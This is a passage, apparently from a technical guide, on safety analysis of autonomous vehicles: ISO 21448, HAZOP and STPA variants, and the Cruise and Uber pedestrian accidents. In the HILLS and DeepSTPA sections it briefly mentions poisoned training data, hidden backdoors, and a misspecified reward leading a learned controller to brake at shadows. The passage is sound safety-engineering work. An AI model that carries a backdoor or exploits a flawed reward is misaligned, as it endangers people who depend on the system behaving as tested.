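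Engineers can search for triggering conditions by starting from a component's known weaknesses or from the conditions in the operating domain. An engineer who knows that a camera copes badly with glare can look for where glare occurs in the domain. Another can go through the domain entry by entry and ask which component each condition could upset. ISO calls for teams to examine planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse, which for the example car might include teenagers jumping in front of it to make it stop. ISO also distinguishes insufficiencies that are dangerous alone from those that are dangerous only in combination with others. If low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera but the radar brake still stops the car, the hazard arises only when some condition defeats the radar as well, so the team must also search for combinations of conditions.

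Software can do part of the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that builds layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages and runs a navigation program through them in simulation. If the program breaks a safety limit, the system flags the layout as an area 3 scenario, though once found it belongs in area 2. The search covers only what its designers made it able to describe, so if the simulator cannot represent a person lying under a car, no number of runs will produce that scenario.

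### When to stop looking

ISO 21448 requires a team to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets its acceptance criteria, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly. Hawkins and colleagues instead ask for evidence that few are missing: reviews by people with different kinds of experience, simulations that let reviewers see what a written scenario means, and comparison with field data to check that the list includes every scenario real vehicles have encountered.

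The objection is correct about counting unknown scenarios, but the team needs to know how often they occur. A hundred unknown types that each occur once in a billion miles together occur once in 10 million miles, a tenth as often as a single type that occurs once in a million. The team can learn something about this combined frequency from how fast new types still appear. Suppose it sorts the example car's first 40,000 encounters with pedestrians into types, and successive batches of 10,000 bring 200, 60, 25 and 15 new ones. A rule from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 48 types have appeared exactly once, the estimate is 48/40,000, or 12 in 10,000.

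The team could decide in advance to keep looking until this figure falls below a set level and reviewers stop adding entries. But the figure depends on how finely the team divides the types, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the next new one will be. It is also reliable only if future conditions resemble those in the log, which may stop being true in the first week of carnival. Measuring the rate of harm directly avoids having to define types, but takes an enormous amount of driving (see "How much testing and driving proves"). Some area 3 scenarios will therefore remain at launch, which is why ISO 21448 also requires monitoring in the field.

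### The Cruise accident

The robotaxi mentioned earlier, which pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath, belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Most of the public detail comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two reports into one timeline and recommends assuming that both were written to put Cruise in the best light.

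The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman crossed on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic. The robotaxi accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan showed a possible collision, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, and she ended up in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. The robotaxi would have avoided her if it had braked immediately, but it sent its braking command half a second later, hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her with a front wheel.

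The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. It stopped again only because her trapped legs made a wheel slip, which the software misclassified as a problem with the car's movement. She survived with severe injuries.

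According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay put partly based on where the impact occurred on the car, and it misclassified this impact as a side collision. Exponent also found errors in locating both the woman and the car, as Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the accident as functional insufficiency.

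Counting new scenario types would probably not have given a warning. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a log of 5 million miles would have a 61% to 95% chance of containing no such collision. Cruise also had little experience of what happens after a collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, notes 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which only five were collisions.

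The prompts could have exposed the hazard only if the team had applied them to the right action. Applying Omission to braking would have missed it, since the car did brake and stop. Applying Commission to pulling over would have exposed it almost at once, since that combination describes a car that moves when it should stay where it is, with somebody underneath. Incorrect would also have exposed it, as a case where the car misjudges the impact and picks the wrong response. STPA has a nearly equivalent prompt, "providing causes hazard", which Baumgart and Punnekkat list in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*. They warn that STPA takes one command at a time and can miss dangerous combinations. Here braking and pulling over were each sensible responses to some collisions, but doing one straight after the other was dangerous.

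The team didn't need to foresee the Nissan to identify the hazard of moving off with someone under the car. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have been expected to track the pedestrian, but the same hazard arises when a cyclist slips under a bumper or a child crawls there after a ball. This is why whole-vehicle analysis leaves causes out at first. A row like the one about the crouching child would have been enough to prompt the team to ask what information the car needs before it moves.

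Pulling over was a safety measure meant to get a damaged car out of traffic, and Cruise had faced criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets. Cruise's software update would have kept the car stationary in this accident. Koopman argues for a stricter rule, under which no car should move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath. He considers a short wait for remote staff justified. The example car's team adopts that rule but must also apply the prompts to staying put, because a car waiting for permission on a tram line creates another hazard.

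## Analysing perception errors with HAZOP guidewords

The whole-vehicle analysis records that the example car might fail to brake for a woman who steps out, but it does not identify the cause. Many of the causes lie in perception, which turns camera images into entries in the world model. Engineers can search for these causes by applying HAZOP guidewords to each flow of information between components, as they would to the flow of liquid or gas through a pipe in a chemical plant.

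### From pipes to software

A classical HAZOP team combines each guideword with a property of the flow, such as its pressure. "No" means that the intended flow is absent, "more" and "less" mean a change in quantity, and "as well as" and "part of" mean that something is added or missing. "Reverse" means the opposite of the intent, so for a pipe carrying cooling water, the team asks what would happen if the water ran backwards. "Other than" means that something else completely replaces what was intended. "Early" and "late" refer to clock time, and "before" and "after" refer to the order of events. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) points out that engineers can apply the method at the very start of development.

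Data has no pressure or temperature, so software engineers shortened the HAZOP list. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey (1999) developed a version called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Its guidewords are omission (no data arrives), commission (data arrives when it should not), early, late and value (the content is wrong). The analyst picks a data flow, states what it should carry and applies each guideword. For each deviation, the analyst records its causes, its effects and any protection already in the design, then either justifies leaving the design alone or recommends a change.

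Pumfrey advises working backwards from the outputs. Software can contribute to a hazard only through its outputs, so if no error in an output is dangerous, the analyst can move quickly through everything that feeds only that output. In the example car, the team would start with the brake command and work back to the detector. Pumfrey first gave analysts a table of precise guidewords for each type of data, but engineers who tried it found it a hindrance and kept rewriting it. He concluded that guidewords matter most for starting discussion.

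### Guidewords for learned perception

SHARD assumes that a flow carries something simple, such as a speed. A world model of a street contains more information and can be wrong in several ways at once. It can omit one pedestrian, include another who isn't there and show a third walking in the wrong direction. Molloy and McDermid therefore returned to the classical HAZOP guidewords and defined each one for perception.

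| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses a relevant element | Woman at the kerb is not in the world model |
| More | Finds more elements than are relevant | Reflections in a shop window add three pedestrians |
| Less | Finds fewer elements than are relevant | Two of six schoolchildren are missing |
| As well as | Adds an element that is not there | Figure on a poster counts as a pedestrian |
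| Part of | Misses an element that is there | Man is detected but not the pushchair in front of him |
| Other than | Puts an element in the wrong class | Seated man counts as a litter bin |
| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong | Woman walking towards the road is recorded as walking away |
| Early | Identifies an element sooner than safety requires | Car slows needlessly for a man 80 metres away |
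| Late | Identifies an element too late for safety | Child is registered only 15 metres ahead |
| Intermittent | Finds an element in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class | Woman vanishes and reappears from frame to frame |

They dropped the guidewords "before" and "after" because the planner uses what is in the world model, regardless of the order in which the elements were identified. They accept that radar echoes can arrive out of order after bouncing off several surfaces, but set this aside for now. They added "intermittent" because real perception systems had failed in this way. Intermittent failure could count as a special case of "no", but a separate guideword makes the team ask about it.

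### When the world model is dangerously wrong

The team is looking for what Molloy and McDermid call a hazardous internal system state, which arises when the system's model of its surroundings or of itself differs significantly from reality. The planner has to rely on the model for both. If the model represents worn brakes as working at full strength, the planner will start braking too late.

The word "significantly" is needed because every world model is slightly wrong. Sensors have limited resolution, and processing takes time. At 50 km/h, a model that is a tenth of a second old places a standing pedestrian 1.4 metres too far away. The planner can allow for an error of that size, but not for a pedestrian who is missing from the model.

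Even a large error may be harmless. Molloy and McDermid present a Tesla's screen showing a cloud formation as a crossing truck, and judge this unlikely to be dangerous because the false truck would disappear as the car drove on. Another Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light, which could be hazardous because the car might slow down where drivers behind it see no reason to. Molloy and McDermid consider the detector's behaviour in the earlier image arguably safe, even though it missed three people, because it found the pedestrian most at risk. To judge a deviation, analysts therefore need to know, beyond the picture itself, what the planner would do with the error and who else is on the road.

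This approach also works without a written design intent, which a learned detector lacks, because a team can compare the world model with the street, for example by checking whether there is a woman at the kerb. *EHAZOP* (2024), an ethical hazard analysis of an assistive robot, instead defines deviations from what the user expects. A team can make the comparison with the street in a meeting room or on labelled test images, but the car can't make it while driving.

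### Filling in the table

The analysis starts from a scenario. Molloy and McDermid's scenario template covers the type of road, the system's goal, any restrictions such as weather, the starting conditions, the trigger, and what counts as success and failure. The example car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry city street with a van close behind. The trigger is a woman stepping out 25 metres ahead. The car succeeds if it stops short of her and the van does not hit it.

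The team next chooses a function, such as detecting pedestrians, and a parameter, which is one piece of information the function needs or delivers. It applies a guideword to the parameter to get a deviation, then works out the consequence, the possible causes and a derived safety requirement that would make the deviation rarer or less harmful.

| Function: parameter | Guideword and deviation | Consequence | Possible cause | Derived requirement |
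|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: presence | **No:** woman is missing from the world model | Car hits her at 50 km/h | Dark coat against a dark shopfront | Radar can trigger the brakes without the camera |
| Detection: presence | **As well as:** figure on a poster is recorded as a person in the road | Car brakes hard and the van runs into it | Few posters in the training images | Radar confirms a pedestrian before the camera can trigger hard braking |
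| Detection: time | **Late:** woman is registered one second late | Car hits her at about 42 km/h | Parked car hides her legs | Firm braking starts within 0.8 seconds of her stepping out |
| Detection: track | **Intermittent:** woman is missing from every fourth frame | Car has no walking speed for her and brakes late | Detector's confidence hovers around its threshold | Tracker keeps her history through short gaps and changes of class |
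| Prediction: direction | **Reverse:** woman entering the road is recorded as leaving it | Car holds its speed and hits her | She is walking backwards, waving to a friend | Software rejects a direction that contradicts her last few positions |

The figure of 0.8 seconds comes from the car's stopping distance. With the usual half second to react, the car needs 20.7 of the 25 metres to stop. It covers the remaining 4.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so it can take at most 0.8 seconds to react. In the "intermittent" row, the tracker needs detections in five consecutive frames to estimate a walking speed. The detector finds the woman in 75% of frames, which may look tolerable in a test report, but never in more than three consecutive frames, so the tracker cannot estimate her speed.

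The first two requirements conflict. If the camera cannot trigger hard braking until the radar confirms the detection, the car depends on the radar to detect everyone, including a child whose weak echo is lost beside a parked lorry. HAZOP exposes this conflict but can't resolve it, because the table doesn't show how often each error occurs.

Some requirements are simple. Molloy and McDermid apply "reverse" to the distance to the vehicle ahead and get a negative number, which a forward-facing sensor cannot physically measure. The software should reject it and flag an error. This requirement is worth writing down even if it seems obvious. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

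### The Uber accident in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 shows how "intermittent" and "late" errors can combine. She was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road at night, away from any crossing. This table condenses the timeline of what the software recorded, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

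| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along that lane |
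| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software treated an unknown object as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Each time it changed her class, it discarded her movement history, which would have shown that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing, although test operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

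Molloy and McDermid use the accident as their example of "late", stating that the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB timeline, the car classified her as a bicycle at that point. It was late in recognising that she was in its path. The radar first detected her when she was more than 100 metres away, so a team that applied "late" only to detection would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, the team would also have had to apply the guideword to the predicted path.

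By then the car was travelling at 70 km/h and had about 22 metres left. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car needed about 27 metres to stop. Braking at that rate immediately would still have cut the impact speed to roughly 28 km/h, if the brakes could have reached full force at once. Instead, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, the same concern as in the "as well as" row for the example car. The software then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard for a collision it could no longer prevent. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

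The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that system active and its sensors working ideally. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

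Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the accident with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is weak evidence that the changes would prevent other accidents, because the engineers already knew the case they were designing for.

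A team that applied the guideword "intermittent" to an object's class would have had to ask what the tracker does when the class changes, and any programmer who knew the tracker could have answered. But the accident isn't a fair test of the revised guidewords, because Molloy and McDermid chose them with reported failures like this one in mind.

### HILLS and the causes inside development

The tables so far treat the detector as a single component, but the cause "few posters in the training images" arose months earlier, when somebody collected the images. Qi, Conmy and colleagues extend HAZOP to such causes in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their method, HILLS, has three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the network's internal structure. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector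 to find a dock and steer into it.

At the system level, the team applied familiar guidewords to parts such as the link from camera to detector. The guideword "no" led them to consider a vehicle that receives no picture, takes no action and drifts off course in the current. One remedy was a second guidance system that uses sound. The team also identified misclassification as a cause of crashes, but at this level they could not examine how the detector came to misclassify objects.

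The development level covers steps such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing training settings. At this level, "more" and "less" refer to the amount of data, and Qi and colleagues added guidewords such as "wrong", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). For "wrong label", they identified human error as the cause, low accuracy as the consequence and checking the labels as one remedy. They also identified poisoned training data and hidden backdoors, which an analysis of the vehicle's behaviour alone would probably have missed. They call problems at this level latent hazards, because a bad label can't directly cause a collision.

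The innermost level produced less useful findings. Its entries include "wrong outputs" caused by too few layers, for which the remedy is deeper layers, and information lost through unsuitable settings. A network designer would already know these, and they don't indicate which docks the vehicle will miss. The paper suggests that a team may skip this level if it has dealt with every hazard at the higher levels.

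For the example car, the development level looks the most useful. The guideword "Incapable" might prompt the team to ask what annotators do when only a pair of shoes is visible under a parked van. If they leave the shoes unlabelled, the detector learns to ignore them.

Connecting the levels is harder. Qi and colleagues propose matching guidewords across levels, so that "no localisation" at one level might explain "no action" at another. They admit that this works only if analysts choose the same words, and they call the choice "quite subjective". They also sketch a network of probabilities linking causes and remedies across levels, but its numbers are illustrative. Their published results are examples from one vehicle and include no comparison to show how many of the problems an ordinary HAZOP would have found.

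### Overlaps, combinations and analysts

Several of the revised guidewords overlap. "No" and "part of" both describe something the detector missed, and Molloy and McDermid suggest that, with experience, much of the list may reduce to false positives and false negatives, perhaps with "more" and "less" kept for counting errors. Overlap does little harm if the team notes the repeated result and moves on. A shorter list saves time, and *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) uses only four guidewords: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. But a team with only "false negative" to prompt it might record a missed pedestrian and never consider one who is detected only intermittently.

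The number of combinations is a bigger problem. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues) applies 17 guidewords to 52 parameters of a general computer vision system, including light sources, the air, objects and the camera. The 884 combinations produced 947 entries, because one combination can have several meanings. The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) puts the list at over 1,000 entries. The list is public, so other teams can use it to fill in their "possible cause" column. It also has some experimental support from a test by Zendel and colleagues, in which six programs that estimate depth from pairs of images did clearly worse than their own average where the listed hazards occurred.

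With six parameters, ten guidewords and twelve scenarios, the team analysing the example car would have 720 combinations to consider. In one of Pumfrey's case studies, two researchers spent about 300 hours analysing 73 deviations in a computer-assisted braking system, or roughly four hours per deviation. At that rate, the car would take about 3,000 hours. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers had to redo much of their analysis as the design changed, and many of the car's combinations would be duplicates. Molloy and McDermid also expect makers to share analyses of common functions, as aviation does with its hazard lists. The A380's steerable landing gear, for example, created the new hazard of landing with the wheels misaligned, which engineers can add to the existing list without starting again.

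The results also depend on who does the work. In another of Pumfrey's trials, a full team spent two days on an aircraft subsystem and analysed only seven flows, partly because some members could not read the design drawings. The team still confirmed a suspected hazard that the previous analysis had not described. On the braking system, two people made much faster progress than an analyst working alone, who tended to run out of ideas or get lost in detail. Pumfrey recommends a full team for the high-level analysis and one or two analysts for the detail. Zendel and colleagues had at least three people analyse each part of their model and then compare results.

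An error in Molloy and McDermid's own tables shows why such checks matter. A car that overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead will brake too late, and one that underestimates it will brake too early, but their analysis of automatic emergency braking has these consequences the wrong way round. Their table for cruise control has the same deviation right, so a second analyst who compared the two tables would probably have caught the mistake.

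## Analysing control with STPA

STPA analysts trace commands, whereas a HAZOP team traces information on its way to the planner. The commands include those that people give the example car from an office. A remote operator lets a stopped car move again, a fleet operator decides when cars may work, and a release team installs new software. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps: define losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and find the loss scenarios that explain them.

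### Losses, hazards and who controls what

A loss is anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The example car's team lists injury, damage to property and delay to emergency vehicles. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an extension of STPA to psychological losses, which might include a passenger becoming too frightened by hard braking to ride again. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to people losing control of AI (see "Language-model agents as the system under analysis").

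The team then names the hazards, which must describe the whole car. "Brake failure" is only one possible cause of a hazard, and "car on the road" is not a hazard because the car has to be there to do its job. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about ten hazards. The example needs three: the car does not brake with a person in its path, it moves with someone touching it or underneath it, or it stands where it blocks trams or ambulances. The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the car must not move while anyone is touching it or underneath it".

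Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The diagram for the example car contains the following:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release team | Software on every car | Install or withdraw an update | Test results, collision reports |
| Fleet operator | When cars work | Suspend or resume service | Weather reports, road closures |
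| Remote operator | One stopped car | Permit the car to move, keep it stopped | Video, fault messages |
| Planner | Brakes, steering, motor | Brake, steer, accelerate | World model, wheel speed |
| Radar brake | Brakes | Brake hard | Radar echoes |

Just drawing the diagram can expose flaws, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. Here, remote operators see near misses every week, but the release team hears only about collisions. An FMEA of the car's parts would not include this problem, because the release team is not one of them.

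Some evidence from shipping suggests that STPA analysts pay more attention to remote operation than analysts using other methods. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites a review of hazard analyses for automated ships, in which only the studies that used STPA explicitly considered communication between the ship and its remote operation centre. But this finding only describes past analyses, and a HAZOP team could examine the same link.

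### Four ways a command can be unsafe

A controller can cause a hazard by giving or withholding a command, by giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Each cell in the table describes a situation in which one of these would be unsafe.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
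|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: brake | Woman steps out 25 metres ahead | Road is empty and a van follows closely | Braking starts more than 0.8 seconds after she steps out | Brakes release while she is still in front of the car |
| Remote operator: permit movement | Tram approaches the stopped car | Cyclist is under the car | Paramedics are still working beside the car | Permission stays valid after a child walks up to the bumper |
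| Fleet operator: suspend service | Snow is about to fall | Cars would stop on a route that ambulances need | Order arrives after streets have flooded | Service resumes while streets are still flooded |
| Release team: install update | Old detector misses wheelchair users | New detector misses children in raincoats | New planner arrives before the detector it depends on | Roll-out continues after the first cars start missing people |

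Braking at half strength belongs under "given", which also covers commands of the wrong size or direction. Each entry describes the true situation rather than what the planner believes, because "The planner does not brake because it believes the road is empty" would mix an unsafe control action with one of its causes. The radar brake does not remove the first entry, because STPA is a worst-case method and a safeguard may not work.

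Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This completeness covers only the ways a command can go wrong. The team still has to think of the situations, as it does with the whole-vehicle prompts.

### Process models and loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a controller would give an unsafe command, or why the system would not carry out a safe one. The controller may break down, follow a bad rule or receive an unsafe command from a higher-level controller. Its process model, which is its belief about what it controls and the surroundings, may also be wrong. For a person, this is usually called a mental model. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during descent. The vibration set off the touchdown signal, so the computer's process model wrongly indicated that the craft had landed. The computer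 disabled the thruster in mid-air and the craft crashed.

The planner's process model consists of the car's world model and some figures about the car, such as how hard it can brake. These figures can become wrong when conditions change. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, describes an autonomous vehicle for which 30 km/h is a safe speed until bad weather makes the road slippery. Suppose the example car's planner assumes that the car can slow at 7 metres per second squared, but a wet road allows only 5. From 50 km/h, the car now needs 26 metres to stop instead of 21. When the woman steps out 25 metres ahead, the car brakes on time but still hits her at about 13 km/h.

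Process models go wrong when feedback is false, late or missing, or when the controller misinterprets correct feedback. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to extend the scenario until it explains why the process model is wrong. In their example, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage because the controller's process model still shows the aircraft in flight. The wheels may be skimming over water, a filter may be delaying the speed signal, or a switch may have failed, and engineers can address each of these causes.

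The same exercise is much harder for learned perception. If the planner does not brake because the detector missed the woman, the team can sometimes complete the scenario with a known triggering condition, such as low sun. Often it can't, because nobody has a theory of when detectors fail. The process model is the weak point of the example car because braking decisions depend on a belief whose possible errors nobody can list. The team therefore needs requirements that limit the harm from a false belief, as well as requirements that make false beliefs less likely.

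The same detector can mislead the remote operator. If her screen draws a box around each person the detector finds, she could easily overlook a child the detector has missed who is crouching by the rear wheel. She also sees the video late. If it arrives a second late and she takes 1.5 seconds to decide and respond, the car moves based on a picture 2.5 seconds old. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time.

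The team turns its loss scenarios into safety requirements.

| Loss scenario | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| Remote operator permits movement on the basis of an old picture | Car moves only if its own close-range sensors find nobody beside or under it at that moment |
| Planner assumes dry-road braking in the rain | Planner assumes 5 metres per second squared whenever the road may be wet |
| Fleet operator keeps cars working because the nearest weather station is 15 km away | Each car leaves service when its own rain sensor reaches the limit, whatever the fleet operator orders |
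| Release team approves a detector after testing it on few children in raincoats | New detector does at least as well as the old one for every group of people in the operational design domain |
| Release team does not hear about near misses | Cars report every emergency stop to the release team within a day |

STPA would also lead the team to the radar brake, which the HAZOP table had already produced. *An STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) claims that STPA identifies all the causes other techniques find, and more. The section "Choosing a method and judging the result" examines the evidence.

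Analysts have the most trouble with the step of finding loss scenarios, which Berger thinks the handbook describes "rather vaguely". Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, has since developed a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025). He wants it to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps.

### When controllers share control

Two controllers acting on the same process can each assume the other will deal with a problem. Leveson and Thomas note that a clear chain of command reduces this risk but may slow the response.

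In the example car, the planner and the radar brake share the brakes. If the planner starts to steer around the woman while braking gently, and the radar brake then commands full braking, the tyres have too little grip left to turn and the car hits her. Either command might have been safe alone. Baumgart and Punnekkat warned that analysts who take one command at a time can miss such combinations. With five controllers, one command for each, and four categories, the team has 20 combinations of command and category to consider. Checking the ten pairs of controllers, each with 16 combinations of categories, adds another 160.

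Hazards can also come from how people and machines interact. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a two-armed robot that holds patients with reduced upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't support them by hand because of the radiation. The paper uses STPA together with SHARD, the software version of HAZOP, and traces many hazards to reasonable actions taken at the wrong moment, such as a radiographer confirming too soon that a patient is ready.

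The team added a requirement that no single action by a user may start the robot's movement or an X-ray. Another requires the system to show at every stage whether it or the radiographer is responsible for starting the next one. The example car needs a similar rule, because a remote operator who thinks the car is waiting for her may not expect it to pull away. Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a model of the procedure and expert assumptions, so they have yet to find out whether the requirements help real patients and radiographers.

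### Adding development to the diagram

In the example, the release team controls updates, but some causes arise earlier, during data collection and training, as the HILLS analysis of the underwater vehicle showed. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) looked at how often STPA analysts had considered those stages. They found 144 papers and kept 31 that applied STPA to learning or autonomous systems. Road vehicles were the most common subject.

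The 31 studies had two gaps. Twenty-nine covered only the system in operation, so a developer who chose the wrong training images would not appear in their diagrams. None of the studies went below the level of a whole component, so a neural network was always a single box.

Qi and colleagues proposed an extension called DeepSTPA to fill both gaps. It keeps the same steps but expands the diagram to show data preparation, training and evaluation as control loops, with developers as the controllers, and to include separate boxes for the network's layers. They demonstrated it on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions in simulation and learns from scores set by a rule called the reward function.

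One unsafe control action in their analysis is a developer writing an incomplete reward function because they forgot a secondary goal. If the example car's developers penalised hitting pedestrians but forgot the van behind, a network could learn to brake hard at every shadow. Analysts who studied only the finished car might notice the needless braking, but their diagram would not show the developer's decision that caused it. This part of DeepSTPA seems useful and fits well with treating the release team as a controller.

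The layer-level results are weaker. In one entry, a layer scans the image with too large a window or step and so extracts too little information. In another, the network's estimate of an action's value differs from the true value. Qi and colleagues attribute this difference to causes such as poor generalisation and infrequent rewards. Their remedies include more varied training data, replaying past experience during training, and adding intermediate rewards.

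These entries read like general advice, as did those at the innermost level of HILLS, and would apply equally to a network that plays video games. The paper's description of the training stage already included experience replay. Under the handbook's rules, a badly sized window would also be a possible cause of a missing brake command, not an unsafe control action itself.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, but they made the comparison themselves, using six qualitative attributes. They rated STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", and they rated DeepSTPA as more costly and more difficult. The baseline was another team's published analysis of an emergency braking system. No independent analysts tried both methods on the same system, and nobody checked whether the extra entries corresponded to real failures. Qi and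 colleagues call the result unsurprising, since a diagram with more commands yields more unsafe commands. A longer list makes a car safer only if the added entries lead to changes that prevent harm.

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to a motorway driving system whose perception, prediction and planning modules are trained together. Some of its results are specific enough to act on. For example, developers might leave tunnel entrances and exits, where the light changes suddenly, out of the training scenarios, and a team can check its data for this. Developers might also reward fast cruising at the expense of safe merging. Other results, such as a requirement to "optimize the network architecture", have the same weakness as DeepSTPA's layer-level advice.

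The evidence for UniSTPA is also a table in which its developers rate it above the alternatives. They assign plain STPA to the later phases of development, but Leveson and Thomas recommend starting it before engineers have made the main design decisions.

### Systems that adapt and controllers that learn

Some systems change their own settings while they work. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) separate the part that does the job from the part that changes it, and treat both as possible sources of hazards. They sort adaptations into four types, shown here with examples for the car.

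| Type | What the system may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Settings that do not affect safety | Cabin temperature |
| I | Settings from a list, each safe in all conditions | Following gap of three or four seconds |
| II | Settings from a list, each safe only in certain conditions | Top speed for dry or wet roads |
| III | Settings that engineers could not show to be safe beforehand | Detection threshold that the car tunes as it drives |

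The type determines what analysts must consider. For the top speed, they would ask what happens if information about rain arrives late and the car keeps its dry-road setting. For the self-tuned threshold, they would also ask whether the car could switch to a safe fallback in time.

Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems and found 8 unsafe control actions for a water heater, 29 for a wireless sensor network and 45 for an underwater vehicle. In one scenario, another example of a faulty process model, the underwater vehicle's stored figures for sensor accuracy are wrong, so it speeds up until its measurements become unreliable. They wrote only one or two loss scenarios for each unsafe control action because there were too many possible combinations. They leave open whether their version works better than plain STPA, and suggest a trial in which separate groups use each.

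A single network that turns sensor readings directly into movements is harder to analyse because it has no separate planner to put in the control structure diagram. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied such a network, which flies a simulated delivery drone through a forest. In place of the usual control structure, they divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They wrote unsafe control actions for obstacle avoidance, then looked for loss scenarios by experiment, varying the wind and the obstacles.

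The drone got past a single tree in every run in still air and in 95% of runs in a wind of 4.5 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. The main cause of failure was avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. The experiment found a limit that a team could hardly have found by discussion, but it did not explain why the network produced these manoeuvres. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have little insight into causes.

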